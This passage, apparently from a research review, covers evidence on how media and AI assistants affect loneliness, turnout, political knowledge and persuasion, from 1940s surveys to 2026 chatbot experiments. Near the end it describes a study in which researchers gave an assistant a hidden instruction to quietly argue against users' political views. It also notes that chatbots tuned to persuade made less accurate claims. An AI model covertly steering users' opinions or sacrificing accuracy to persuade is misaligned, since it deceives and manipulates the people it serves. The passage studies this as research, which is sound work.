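Kraut's results don't give an obvious forecast for AI assistants, which are neither friends nor strangers. The largest experiment so far comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, impersonal or a free choice of topic), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

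The differences between groups were small. People assigned to personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all nine groups, people who used the chatbot more ended lonelier and spent less time with other people.

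That last result got much of the attention, but it has the same weakness as the 1998 study. Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants decide how long to use it, so people who were having a bad month might have talked to it more. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, or roughly two and a half hours over the whole trial. Many Americans watch that much television in a day, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when someone spends their evenings talking to a chatbot.

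All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely than not using one. Loneliness scores can change during a study for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In the one-week experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each chatbot session, but loneliness also fell over the week in a control group that had no chatbot.

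In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned some of their 183 participants to talk to the companion app Replika every day and others to play word games. After 21 days, they found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

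The longest study so far lasted about a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Kraut is one of the authors. About twelve months later 439 of them answered again, of whom 108 had stopped using the service. Those who used it more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size of this indirect effect:

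−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

So someone whose use was one standard deviation higher would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a very small difference. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey and could not tell whether it fell after people started using the chatbot or had been low all along. How intensively people used the chatbot at the start did not directly predict their later well-being.

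Another problem is that 63% of participants did not come back. Most of them had left the survey platform, and people with lower well-being and lighter use were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but not for the rest. The study is still better evidence than a single survey, and it gives some support to the worry that companion chatbots replace human company for at least some users.

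### Early adopters and missing comparison groups

Following the same people over time can reverse what a single survey suggests. In one of the early studies that Kraut's review describes, greater internet use went with a fall in visits over time. Yet in the same data, people who communicated online with someone also tended to telephone and visit that person more, which could suggest that the internet encouraged visits. Close friends use every way of keeping in touch, so a single survey could not separate the effect of closeness from the effect of the internet.

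Repeated surveys and interviews can also show which people changed and what they gave up. They are much worse at showing what caused the changes, particularly once nearly everyone has the medium. Kraut's team had this problem with a controlled experiment they planned in 1998. They offered free internet service to half of the households that had bought a computer and gave the other half $225. Six months later, 94% of the first group and 84% of the second were online.

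The two groups differed by only ten percentage points in access. If getting online changed a person's loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups would be:

0.2 × (0.94 − 0.84) = 0.02 standard deviations

An experiment needs about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 40,000 to detect one of 0.02. The researchers stopped comparing the groups and analysed everyone together. Experiments with AI assistants face the same difficulty. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* followed 149 people for five weeks. Researchers encouraged one group to use AI for emotional support, while the comparison group kept using the internet and AI as usual.

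Comparing users with non-users may not work either, because users' habits can affect non-users too. A conversation with an AI assistant gives company to one person at most, while a telephone call gives it to two. If our renter starts telling her troubles to an assistant and rings her sister less, her sister loses those calls too, even if she has never used AI. Researchers who compared the two sisters would find that both had less contact, and might conclude that AI had made no difference.

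Forecasts based on early adopters can also be wrong, because early adopters differ from later ones. *The Internet, 1995-2000* reports that internet users in the late 1990s were more likely to be young, male, well educated and well off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medium lowers loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations for outgoing people and raises it by 0.1 for shy people. If 80% of early adopters are outgoing, their loneliness falls by 0.06 on average. If everyone then adopts the medium, and half the population is shy, the average effect is zero, even though the effect on each group hasn't changed.

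Studying early adopters can also make a medium look more harmful than it will be once more people use it. This may have happened with the Pittsburgh families because their friends were not yet online. An AI assistant is useful even if a user's friends don't have one, so there is less reason to expect this harm to fade as adoption spreads. It could even grow if the friends a person might have called are busy talking to their own assistants.

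## Comparisons of places that got a medium early or late: effects on knowledge and votes

The Notel study had only one town that was getting television for the first time. Most earlier media reached some places years before others, so economists have since made the same kind of comparison with thousands of counties, districts and towns. With so many places, a chance event in one town, such as its best club organizer moving away, hardly affects the result. Researchers can also use election returns, which officials recorded long before anyone planned a study. These comparisons are the best evidence of what earlier media did to knowledge and votes across whole populations.

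### How an uneven roll-out becomes an experiment

American television stations opened first in the largest cities, but two interruptions to the rollout had nothing to do with local politics. The government banned new stations during the Second World War. In September 1948, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, stopped issuing licences because neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. It resumed in April 1952, so a city that just missed the deadline waited years longer for television than a similar city that just met it.

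In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) used these gaps to estimate television's effect on voter turnout. As in the Notel study, the effect is the change in places that got television minus the change in places that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that turnout falls from 50% to 46% in counties that get television and from 45% to 43% in counties still waiting for it. Television's effect is then −4 − (−2), or −2 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is correct only if their turnout would have changed by the same amount without television.

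That assumption could easily fail. Counties with early television were richer and more urban, so anything else that discouraged voting in big cities in the late 1940s would look like an effect of television. Gentzkow avoided much of this problem by comparing rural counties that received signals from a big city with equally rural counties that were too far away to get them. Chicago's stations, for example, reached Newton County in Indiana, which had no urban population and 27 people per square mile. The estimated fall in turnout for each year of television shrank from 0.42 percentage points to 0.14 after Gentzkow adjusted for population, income and other county characteristics.

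The late places must also lack the medium. In 1952 some people in counties without a station said they had watched campaign programmes, perhaps while travelling. Such viewing makes the two groups more alike, so the estimate comes out too small. The medium also has to spread quickly once it arrives, or the late places will catch up before any effect shows. Television spread quickly, going from almost no households to about 70% within five years in many areas.

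Researchers usually check that the two groups were changing in parallel before the medium arrived. Bühler and Dickens (2024), in *From Couch to Poll*, a study of Canadian television, argue that this isn't enough, because districts near the country's economic centres were likely to get a good signal early whatever the exact order in which transmitters opened. They shuffled the opening dates 500 times and calculated the average signal each district would have received. They then compared each district's real signal with this average, because the difference was mostly luck.

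### What television replaced

Gentzkow found that television lowered voter turnout in the United States, although broadcasters had expected it to produce better-informed citizens and one wrote of an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". He estimates that by 1970 it had lowered turnout outside the South by 5.6 percentage points in midterm elections, when Americans elect Congress but not a president. That is about half of the fall since the 1950s, though other versions of the calculation put the effect anywhere from 4.1 to 9.5 points. The estimate for presidential elections is 3.1 points, about a quarter of the fall, but this could be due to chance.

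The likely reason is that people who took up television gave up sources that had told them more about politics. In a national survey of 1,899 people in 1952, those in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio. Television carried little news at the time. The evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes until 1963.

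People in counties with television were also 25 percentage points less likely to be able to name the candidate they planned to vote for in the House of Representatives. Before the election, there was no clear difference for Senate or governor candidates. This fits the explanation, because a station whose signal covered several House districts had little time for any one of them. But the survey covered only one year, so Gentzkow could not check whether these people had known less before television came. He also expected knowledge of House candidates to suffer most where a station's area contained many districts, but the survey answers did not follow that pattern, although turnout did.

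Canada provides a clearer test because, until 1958, its regulator allowed only one television station in each area, so viewers could not choose between public and private television. Public stations covered the nation as a whole, while private stations carried more than twice as much local information, partly because it was cheap to make. Bühler and Dickens found that turnout fell only in districts with public television. Entertainment and newspaper decline can't explain the difference, since both kinds of station showed similar amounts of entertainment and newspapers lost readers at similar rates in both kinds of district. Members of Parliament from districts with private television also spoke more about their own communities and were more willing to vote against their party.

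Newspapers, by contrast, raised turnout. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) studied American daily papers that opened or closed between 1869 and 2004. One additional paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of this effect came from the first paper in a town. The papers did not measurably change each party's share of the vote, even when they openly supported one party. The estimates are precise enough to rule out moderate effects on vote share.

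These results suggest looking at which sources people stop using when they start using AI assistants, and whether the assistants cover the same subjects. If our renter stops reading her city's newspaper and the assistant has few local sources, she could learn more about housing policy in general and less about which council members voted for the tax.

### The persuasion rate

Turnout studies measure how a whole place changed. To compare how strongly different messages affect the people who meet them, economists use the persuasion rate, which is the share of those not already convinced whom exposure to a message wins over. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, collected such rates for advertising, fundraising and politics, using this formula:

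f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, as a percentage.
- yT is the share of people who do what the message asks, such as voting for a party, in places that got the medium.
- yC is the same share in places that did not get it.
- eT is the share of people exposed to the message in places that got the medium.
- eC is the share exposed in places that did not.
- y0 is the share who would do what the message asks even if nobody were exposed to it.

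Take some invented round numbers. Support for a party is 51% in towns with a new channel and 50% in towns without it. In the first group 60% of people meet the channel's message, and in the second group 40% do, perhaps through other programmes. Half of people would support the party anyway. Then:

f = 100 × (0.51 − 0.50)/(0.60 − 0.40) × 1/(1 − 0.50) = 10%

The channel brought the message to an extra 20% of people and raised support by one point, so one in twenty of those extra people changed sides. But half of them already agreed with the message, so it persuaded one in ten of the rest.

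A forecaster can use the formula in reverse to estimate a message's effect on support from its persuasion rate. If the rate is 10% and half of people are unconvinced, a message that reaches an extra 2% of the population raises support by only 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50, or a tenth of a percentage point.

Exposure is usually the least reliable number in the formula for the persuasion rate. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) studied Fox News, a conservative channel that cable companies introduced in 20% of American towns between 1996 and 2000. Comparing 9,256 towns, it found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points of the vote where the channel was available. The estimated persuasion rate ranged from 3% to 28%, depending on how the audience was measured. The rate is much higher when the audience includes only regular viewers instead of anyone who ever watches, because the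 same change in votes is attributed to fewer people.

*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) raises the more basic problem that the usual formula doesn't, in general, give the true persuasion rate for any group. One reason is that y0 is normally measured for the whole population, while the people who see or hear a message only because a new channel arrived may be unusually easy or hard to persuade. Published persuasion rates are therefore best treated as rough guides.

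### When control of a medium changes

Control of German radio changed while its transmitters stayed in place. The stations avoided politics until 1929, when the government began to broadcast political news in its own favour and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of radio. Nazi officials gave 28 radio speeches in the five weeks before the March election, 16 of them by Hitler.

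Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated how well each of more than 900 districts could receive radio from the terrain and the transmitters' location and power. In 1928, when radio was not political, reception had no relation to the Nazi vote. In September 1930, the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, compared with an estimated 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio.

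The reversal makes the evidence unusually strong. Any other reason for districts with good reception to vote less for the Nazis would have had to reverse in early 1933 too. Adena and colleagues also ran 120 checks on elections in which political radio should have had no effect. Four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about six. But the 1933 election was not free. The government had arrested Communist leaders, and terror was spreading. If intimidation was worse in places with good reception, part of the study's estimated effect of radio would be due to intimidation.

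The researchers calculate persuasion rates of 36.8% for 1930 and 9.8% for 1933, assuming that four voters listened to each registered radio. If there were only two, both rates would roughly double. It looks as if the democratic government was nearly four times as persuasive as the Nazis, but most of the gap comes from the formula's last term. The 1930 message was *not* to vote for extremists, so the only people left to persuade were the 22.3% who would otherwise have voted Nazi. In 1933 the message was to vote Nazi, and 59% were left to persuade. If about half of voters were listening each time, the formula gives almost exactly the published rates:

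1930: 100 × 0.041/0.50 × 1/0.223 ≈ 37%

1933: 100 × 0.029/0.50 × 1/0.59 ≈ 10%

The effect on the vote itself was only 1.4 times as large in 1930 as in 1933. The same problem affects comparisons between media, such as these rates that Adena and colleagues list beside their own:

| Source | Message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Russian television channel, 1999 | Do not vote for the government's party | 65% |
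| German radio, 1930 | Do not vote for extremists | 36.8% |
| *Washington Post* | Vote for the Democrat | 20% |
| Fox News, 2000 | Vote Republican | 12% |
| German radio, 1933 | Vote Nazi | 9.8% |

The two highest rates are for messages *against* a party. These are easier to follow than messages for a party, because people can stay at home or vote for any other party. A forecaster who used the 65% rate for an AI assistant that favoured one candidate would probably greatly overestimate its effect.

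A persuasion rate can also hide people who turn against a message. In the later 1930s, when deportations of Jews depended largely on neighbours denouncing them, Nazi radio on average increased the number deported from a town. But radio reduced deportations in towns that had had a Jewish community in the Middle Ages and no pogrom during the Black Death, which the study takes as a sign of weak anti-Semitism. If an AI assistant persuaded some users of a view and turned as many others against it, the average would show no effect.

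Most of these studies cover one or two elections. DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell whether the Fox News effect would fade as viewers learned to allow for the channel's bias. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) followed the effect from 2000 to 2020 and found that the channel had moved Americans' ideology and party loyalty to the right, and had helped Republican candidates over the past decade. This suggests that a medium's effect may grow beyond the half a point found in Fox News's first few years.

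### Fewer voices and more choice

American broadcast television had only a few, similar channels. In *Media and Polarization*, Campante and Hojman (2010) used Gentzkow's comparison of early and late counties to test whether this kind of television made politics less divided. They found that members of Congress from places that got television early moved towards the political centre, compared with those from places that got it later.

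Campante and Hojman consider two explanations for the fall in polarization. People who all watch the same few channels may come to hold more similar views, and politicians follow them. Or television may interest people who did not read newspapers, and these new voters tend to be moderates. The second would raise turnout, while the first would lower it, because people have less reason to vote when the parties are more alike. Turnout rose where few homes had had a radio, which fits the second explanation, and fell where radio was already common, which fits the first. Polarization fell less in poorer and less educated places, where television should have attracted the most new voters, so the researchers think that watching the same channels mattered more.

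This is the closest that roll-out studies come to measuring convergence, but it is indirect because the study measured politicians' positions rather than voters' beliefs. Voters' opinions could stay as far apart as before while their representative moved to the centre to please both sides.

Cable television and the internet later gave people far more choice. Markus Prior argues in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that this widened gaps in political knowledge. When every channel showed news at dinner time, viewers waiting for a comedy watched the news and learned something. With cable, they could watch a comedy straight away, while people who liked news could watch it all day. Average knowledge might therefore stay the same while the gap between the two groups grew.

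Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 and reached 1,650 of them again in 2003. They ranked ten kinds of programme, and Prior turned their answers into a score from 0, for people who liked news best, to 5, for people who disliked it. Among people with neither cable nor home internet, this score made almost no difference to political knowledge in the second survey, once he allowed for what they had known in the first. Among people with both, the difference between the two ends of the scale was:

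5 × (0.03 − 0.23 − 0.22) = −2.1 points on the knowledge test

This evidence is weaker than evidence from roll-outs because people decided for themselves whether to buy cable. Someone who was already losing interest in politics might have subscribed to watch films. Prior also analysed the data in two other ways. One analysis showed a clear gap only for cable, and the other only for the internet.

People choose nearly every topic they raise with an AI assistant, so Prior's argument probably applies to assistants even more than to cable. Our renter can learn a lot about the property tax if she asks, but an assistant that waits for her questions won't tell her that the council has voted. A newspaper might have put the vote on its front page, where she would have seen it while looking for the sports results.

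### Mobile internet and trust in government

The largest roll-out study covers 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use on a phone. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, people's approval of their government fell as coverage in their region grew.

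The details suggest that information caused at least part of the fall in trust in government. Trust fell only where the internet was uncensored, and it fell more where the government censored newspapers and television. Scandals such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, raised people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G. So some of the people who lost trust may have been forming a more accurate picture of their government. As 3G spread in Europe, parties in power lost votes and populist opposition parties gained votes, but other opposition parties did not.

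A 3G network carries whatever people choose to look at, including reports of corruption and false rumours about it. The study can't separate the network's effect from that of social media, which was growing at the same time and which many people used mainly on their phones.

### Where the studies conflict

The findings differ most clearly on party votes. German radio and Fox News changed them, but American newspapers and Canadian television did not. The Canadian result is easy to explain if the stations did not favour a party. The newspaper result is harder to explain, because many papers openly did. Perhaps readers bought the paper that already agreed with them, or discounted what it said because they knew which party it supported. But Americans could also choose whether to watch Fox News, and nobody has tested which difference between Fox News and the newspapers explains the results.

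Television lowered turnout in the United States, while newspapers raised it. Gentzkow cites work by the economist David Strömberg, who found that radio raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. Radio carried more political news than television, and people can listen to it while they read a newspaper. According to Bühler and Dickens, studies of the internet tend to find less political engagement, but results vary by country and some studies find that it encourages protests.

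Gentzkow and Prior appear to disagree about whether television taught people about politics because they compare it with different things. Gentzkow compares the television of 1952 with the newspapers and radio it displaced, while Prior compares the longer newscasts of the 1960s and 1970s with the cable channels that followed. People could have learned less from the evening news than from a newspaper, but more than from a film channel.

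The effects of new media on beliefs vary too much in this record for a single number to summarize them. Before applying one of these estimates to AI assistants, a forecaster should check what the earlier medium replaced, who controlled it, and how easily people could avoid the news.

### Why AI assistants allow few such comparisons

OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day, 30 November 2022. No licence freeze or valley delayed its arrival in some places, as happened with television. China, Russia and North Korea did not have access, but they differ from other countries in so many ways, including censorship, that a comparison would show little about the effects of AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that where access to AI is unusual, its users are more likely to be politically engaged or technically skilled, so users in different countries are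 not comparable either.

The best-known exception is Italy, which lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Researchers used the ban to study work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers produced about half as much code in the first two working days, then recovered as people got around the block. Many used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that these users dilute the estimate of the ban's effect, because researchers count them as lacking ChatGPT when they still have it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available during the ban.

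These studies did not measure beliefs, and a study that tried would probably have found nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of Italian adults had been asking ChatGPT about some political question, that half of them stopped, and that its answers had a persuasion rate of 10% among the half of people not already convinced. The ban would have changed national opinion by:

0.025 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.00125

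That is an eighth of a percentage point. Researchers would have had to survey about 2.5 million people in Italy and as many in another country to detect it reliably. A ban today would affect far more people, but they would also have more alternatives and more practice at getting around it.

Google's AI Overviews provide a better comparison, because Google released them country by country. They became a standard part of American searches in May 2024 but did not reach the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to study visits to Wikipedia. They counted visits from search engines to both versions of about 500,000 articles that exist in English and German, and of a similar number that exist in English and French. Visits to the English versions had followed much the same trend as visits to the German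 and French ones in the five months before the American launch. Afterwards, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% compared with the German ones and 4.82% compared with the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

The effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. The finding is good evidence of substitution, the mechanism that Gentzkow found for television, but it doesn't show whether people ended up knowing less.

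Researchers could use the same gap to study opinions, but the summaries arrived in the United States six months before a presidential election. If American opinion then moved differently from German opinion, the campaign would be a much more obvious cause than the summaries.

### Comparing months and words instead of places

Because there are no places without AI to use as a comparison, some researchers compare the months before and after ChatGPT's launch. For *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 7 million posts and comments in Reddit's largest political forum. They scored the wording of each from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) and used the same months a year earlier as the comparison. They conclude that ChatGPT made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative,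 while discussion became less hostile.

The figures they report suggest another explanation for the polarization:

| Users | Change after November 2021, without ChatGPT | Change after November 2022, with ChatGPT | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group's wording changed much after ChatGPT's launch. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues had sorted users into liberals and conservatives by their comments from June to November 2021. Some of those users had used partisan phrases in those months by chance, and would be expected to look more moderate from December on regardless of any other change. There was no such shift in 2022 because the sorting period had ended long before. This could account for most of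 the result, so the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT polarized anyone.

A useful check is to repeat the calculation for dates when nothing happened. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for 66 such dates. The estimate for ChatGPT's launch date fell within the range of the other 66, so ordinary ups and downs could have produced it.

Another approach compares words. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compared words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", with words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, people said the ChatGPT words more often than the comparison words predicted. The method works only if ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words, which is hard to guarantee because it might be changing language in general.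 People can also pick up words from an AI assistant without changing their opinions.

Researchers can avoid these problems by deciding at random who gets a chatbot, as Ash, Galletta and Opocher did with Californian voters in 2024. But such experiments can't show what happens when a whole town changes its habits at once and its newspaper loses readers. Researchers could probably study that best when companies release a feature in one country before another. They would have to survey people in both countries before the release, as Williams's team did in Notel.

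## Controlled experiments: how far messages and chatbots change minds

In controlled experiments, researchers decide at random who gets a message, so they don't have to wait for a licence freeze or a staggered release. The results are harder to apply to everyday life, because these experiments usually find much larger effects than studies of ordinary voters do.

### An old puzzle

During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues interviewed the same 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that the campaign mostly strengthened preferences people already had. Those who followed it most closely had usually made up their minds beforehand. The few people who changed their preference seemed to be influenced more by friends and family than by newspapers or radio.

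Meanwhile, psychologists were changing people's opinions fairly easily in classrooms and army camps. In many experiments, a third to a half of the audience changed their opinion. In Erie County, by the psychologist Carl Hovland's account, the whole campaign changed the position of about 5%. Hovland argued in a 1959 article that both figures could be right, because the two kinds of study differ in who is exposed, to what, and for how long.

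In an experiment everyone hears the message, including people who disagree with it. Outside, people choose what to read and listen to, and much of the audience for a political message already agrees. Say a speech persuades a third of the opponents who hear it, but only 20% of the public listens and three-quarters of those listeners were on the speaker's side from the start. The share of the public that changes its mind is:

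0.33 × 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 0.017

So a speech that wins over one opponent in three in the laboratory would move about one person in 60 outside it.

Experiments and election surveys also cover different topics. Experimenters tend to pick questions on which opinions can shift, since they learn little if nobody changes their mind, while election surveys ask about party loyalties that people may have held since childhood. In a classroom, people may also trust the message more because of the teacher's authority, and nobody argues against it. Someone who hears the argument at home might repeat it at dinner, where a relative could talk her out of it.

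Finally, experimenters usually ask for opinions within minutes of the message, but a survey may come weeks later, when people have forgotten the argument or heard opposing ones.

Barabas and Jerit (2010) tested Hovland's explanation directly in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, using a yearly government announcement about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In March 2007 they gave some survey respondents a short passage about when the programme's fund would run out. The passage raised respondents' knowledge and shifted their opinions. The government announced much the same facts in April, and when the researchers surveyed people again, they found no detectable effect on the public as a whole. The announcement did affect people who were likely to have seen the news coverage, but less than the passage had affected survey respondents.

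In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (2013), Jerit, Barabas and Clifford used the same newspaper stories in a laboratory and a field experiment. They invited a random half of 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to a university computer room, where some of those who came read four stories about state politics. Among the other half, 3,000 households got a free Sunday newspaper containing those stories, and everyone got a questionnaire by post. The stories had significantly larger effects in the computer room, especially on opinions. The difference was smaller when the delays between reading and answering were more similar, which supports Hovland's point about timing.

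### Effects that a vote count misses

Some critics, including the sociologist Todd Gitlin, thought the surveys had looked for the wrong thing. In *Media Sociology*, Gitlin argues that researchers had defined effects so narrowly that surveys were likely to find only slight ones. For example, a newspaper might change no reader's vote but still determine what its readers argue about.

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, showed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, a newscast each day for most of a week. They had edited the recordings so that some people saw extra stories on a particular problem, such as weaknesses in American defence. Those viewers came to rate that problem as more important, and gave it more weight when judging the president's performance. The researchers present this as support for Lippmann's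 account of the press. The study had only a few dozen participants, and they could not switch channels.

An AI assistant that only responds to questions can still influence which parts of a problem seem important. Suppose a renter who opposes a property tax asks whether it will raise rents. An answer that spends three paragraphs on housing supply could change what she thinks the dispute is about, even if she still opposes the tax.

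### Chatbots in survey experiments

Most experiments on persuasion by AI follow the old laboratory design. Participants state an opinion, talk for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to change it, and state their opinion again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, which comprised three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average conversation moved people about 9 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with a control group. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the effect reached about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed.

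The same models were between 41% and 52% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single written message of about 200 words. Tailoring arguments to the person made little difference, though people often worry about this method most. Chatbots were most persuasive when they included many facts and figures, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

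Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was around 10 points. The smaller American effect is roughly what Hovland would have predicted, because Americans had spent nine years forming a view of Trump.

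It is less clear how long such effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. When it posed as a member of the other party and agreed with the participant on an issue, the gap between how warmly participants felt towards the two parties shrank by 11% relative to a comparison group. Their own position on the issue did not move. When 1,627 of the 1,983 participants answered again at least four weeks later, all but one of the differences between groups had disappeared.

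In all these experiments, people talked with the chatbot because researchers asked them to. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot unless asked.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an assistant's maker tries to persuade people while they use it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up.

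Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and people who already used another one could bring its notes about them. The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random for eight weeks, from August 2026:

- 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
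- 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
- 632 people used the ordinary version and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden instruction had the assistant bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it fits into many everyday conversations and few Americans have firm views on it. They paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

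After eight weeks, people with the quietly arguing assistant had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards its side. The single open conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. If the final question had been a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the assistant would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and the 0.034 estimate only narrowly rules it out.

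The open conversation's effect, 0.49 points on a five-point scale, is in line with the earlier experiments. That is 12% of the scale's range, compared with the average of 9% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. So these participants were not unusually stubborn, and the difference lay in how the argument reached them.

### The effect on those who met the argument

After five weeks, only a third of participants in the hidden-instruction group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers had expected nearly all of them to have such a conversation, so they added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for every group. By the end, the share had reached 60%. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

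Dividing the overall effect by the share exposed gives a rough effect per exposed person:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on the 40% who never encountered the argument, which seems safe unless it altered the assistant's other answers. It also assumes that nobody in the comparison groups encountered similar arguments, though some probably did, since people can raise basic income themselves. The result describes only the people the instruction reached. People who never talk to an assistant about money might respond quite differently if they did.

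Velez and colleagues calculate this more carefully. They count only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and subtract the share of people in the comparison groups who had such a conversation anyway. By this measure, the hidden instruction raised exposure by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068.

Either way, the effect per exposed person is still far below 0.36. The tenfold gap between the two kinds of persuasion therefore has two parts:

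0.36 / 0.034 ≈ 2.0 × 5.3

The factor of 2.0 arises because the instruction led only about half of the group to encounter the argument. The factor of 5.3 arises because the argument had much less effect on those who encountered it. On these figures, an assistant that reached every user in this way would still have had less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

Part of the reason must be length. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a quiet conversation and 212 in the open one. Time may matter too, as the study's other estimates suggest:

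| Situation | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the quiet assistant, averaged over everyone given it | 0.034 |
| The same, per person who met the argument | 0.068 |
| The same, among people who had a suitable conversation in the day before the survey | 0.14 |
| Paid to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it | 0.17 |
| One open argument about basic income, at the end of the study | 0.36 |
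| One open argument about basic income, in a separate online survey | 0.56 or 0.82, depending on the model |

The effect is larger in situations that more closely resemble a laboratory. The third row needs some caution, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. The effect of the social media conversations had fallen from 0.17 to 0.10 three weeks later, so some fading is likely.

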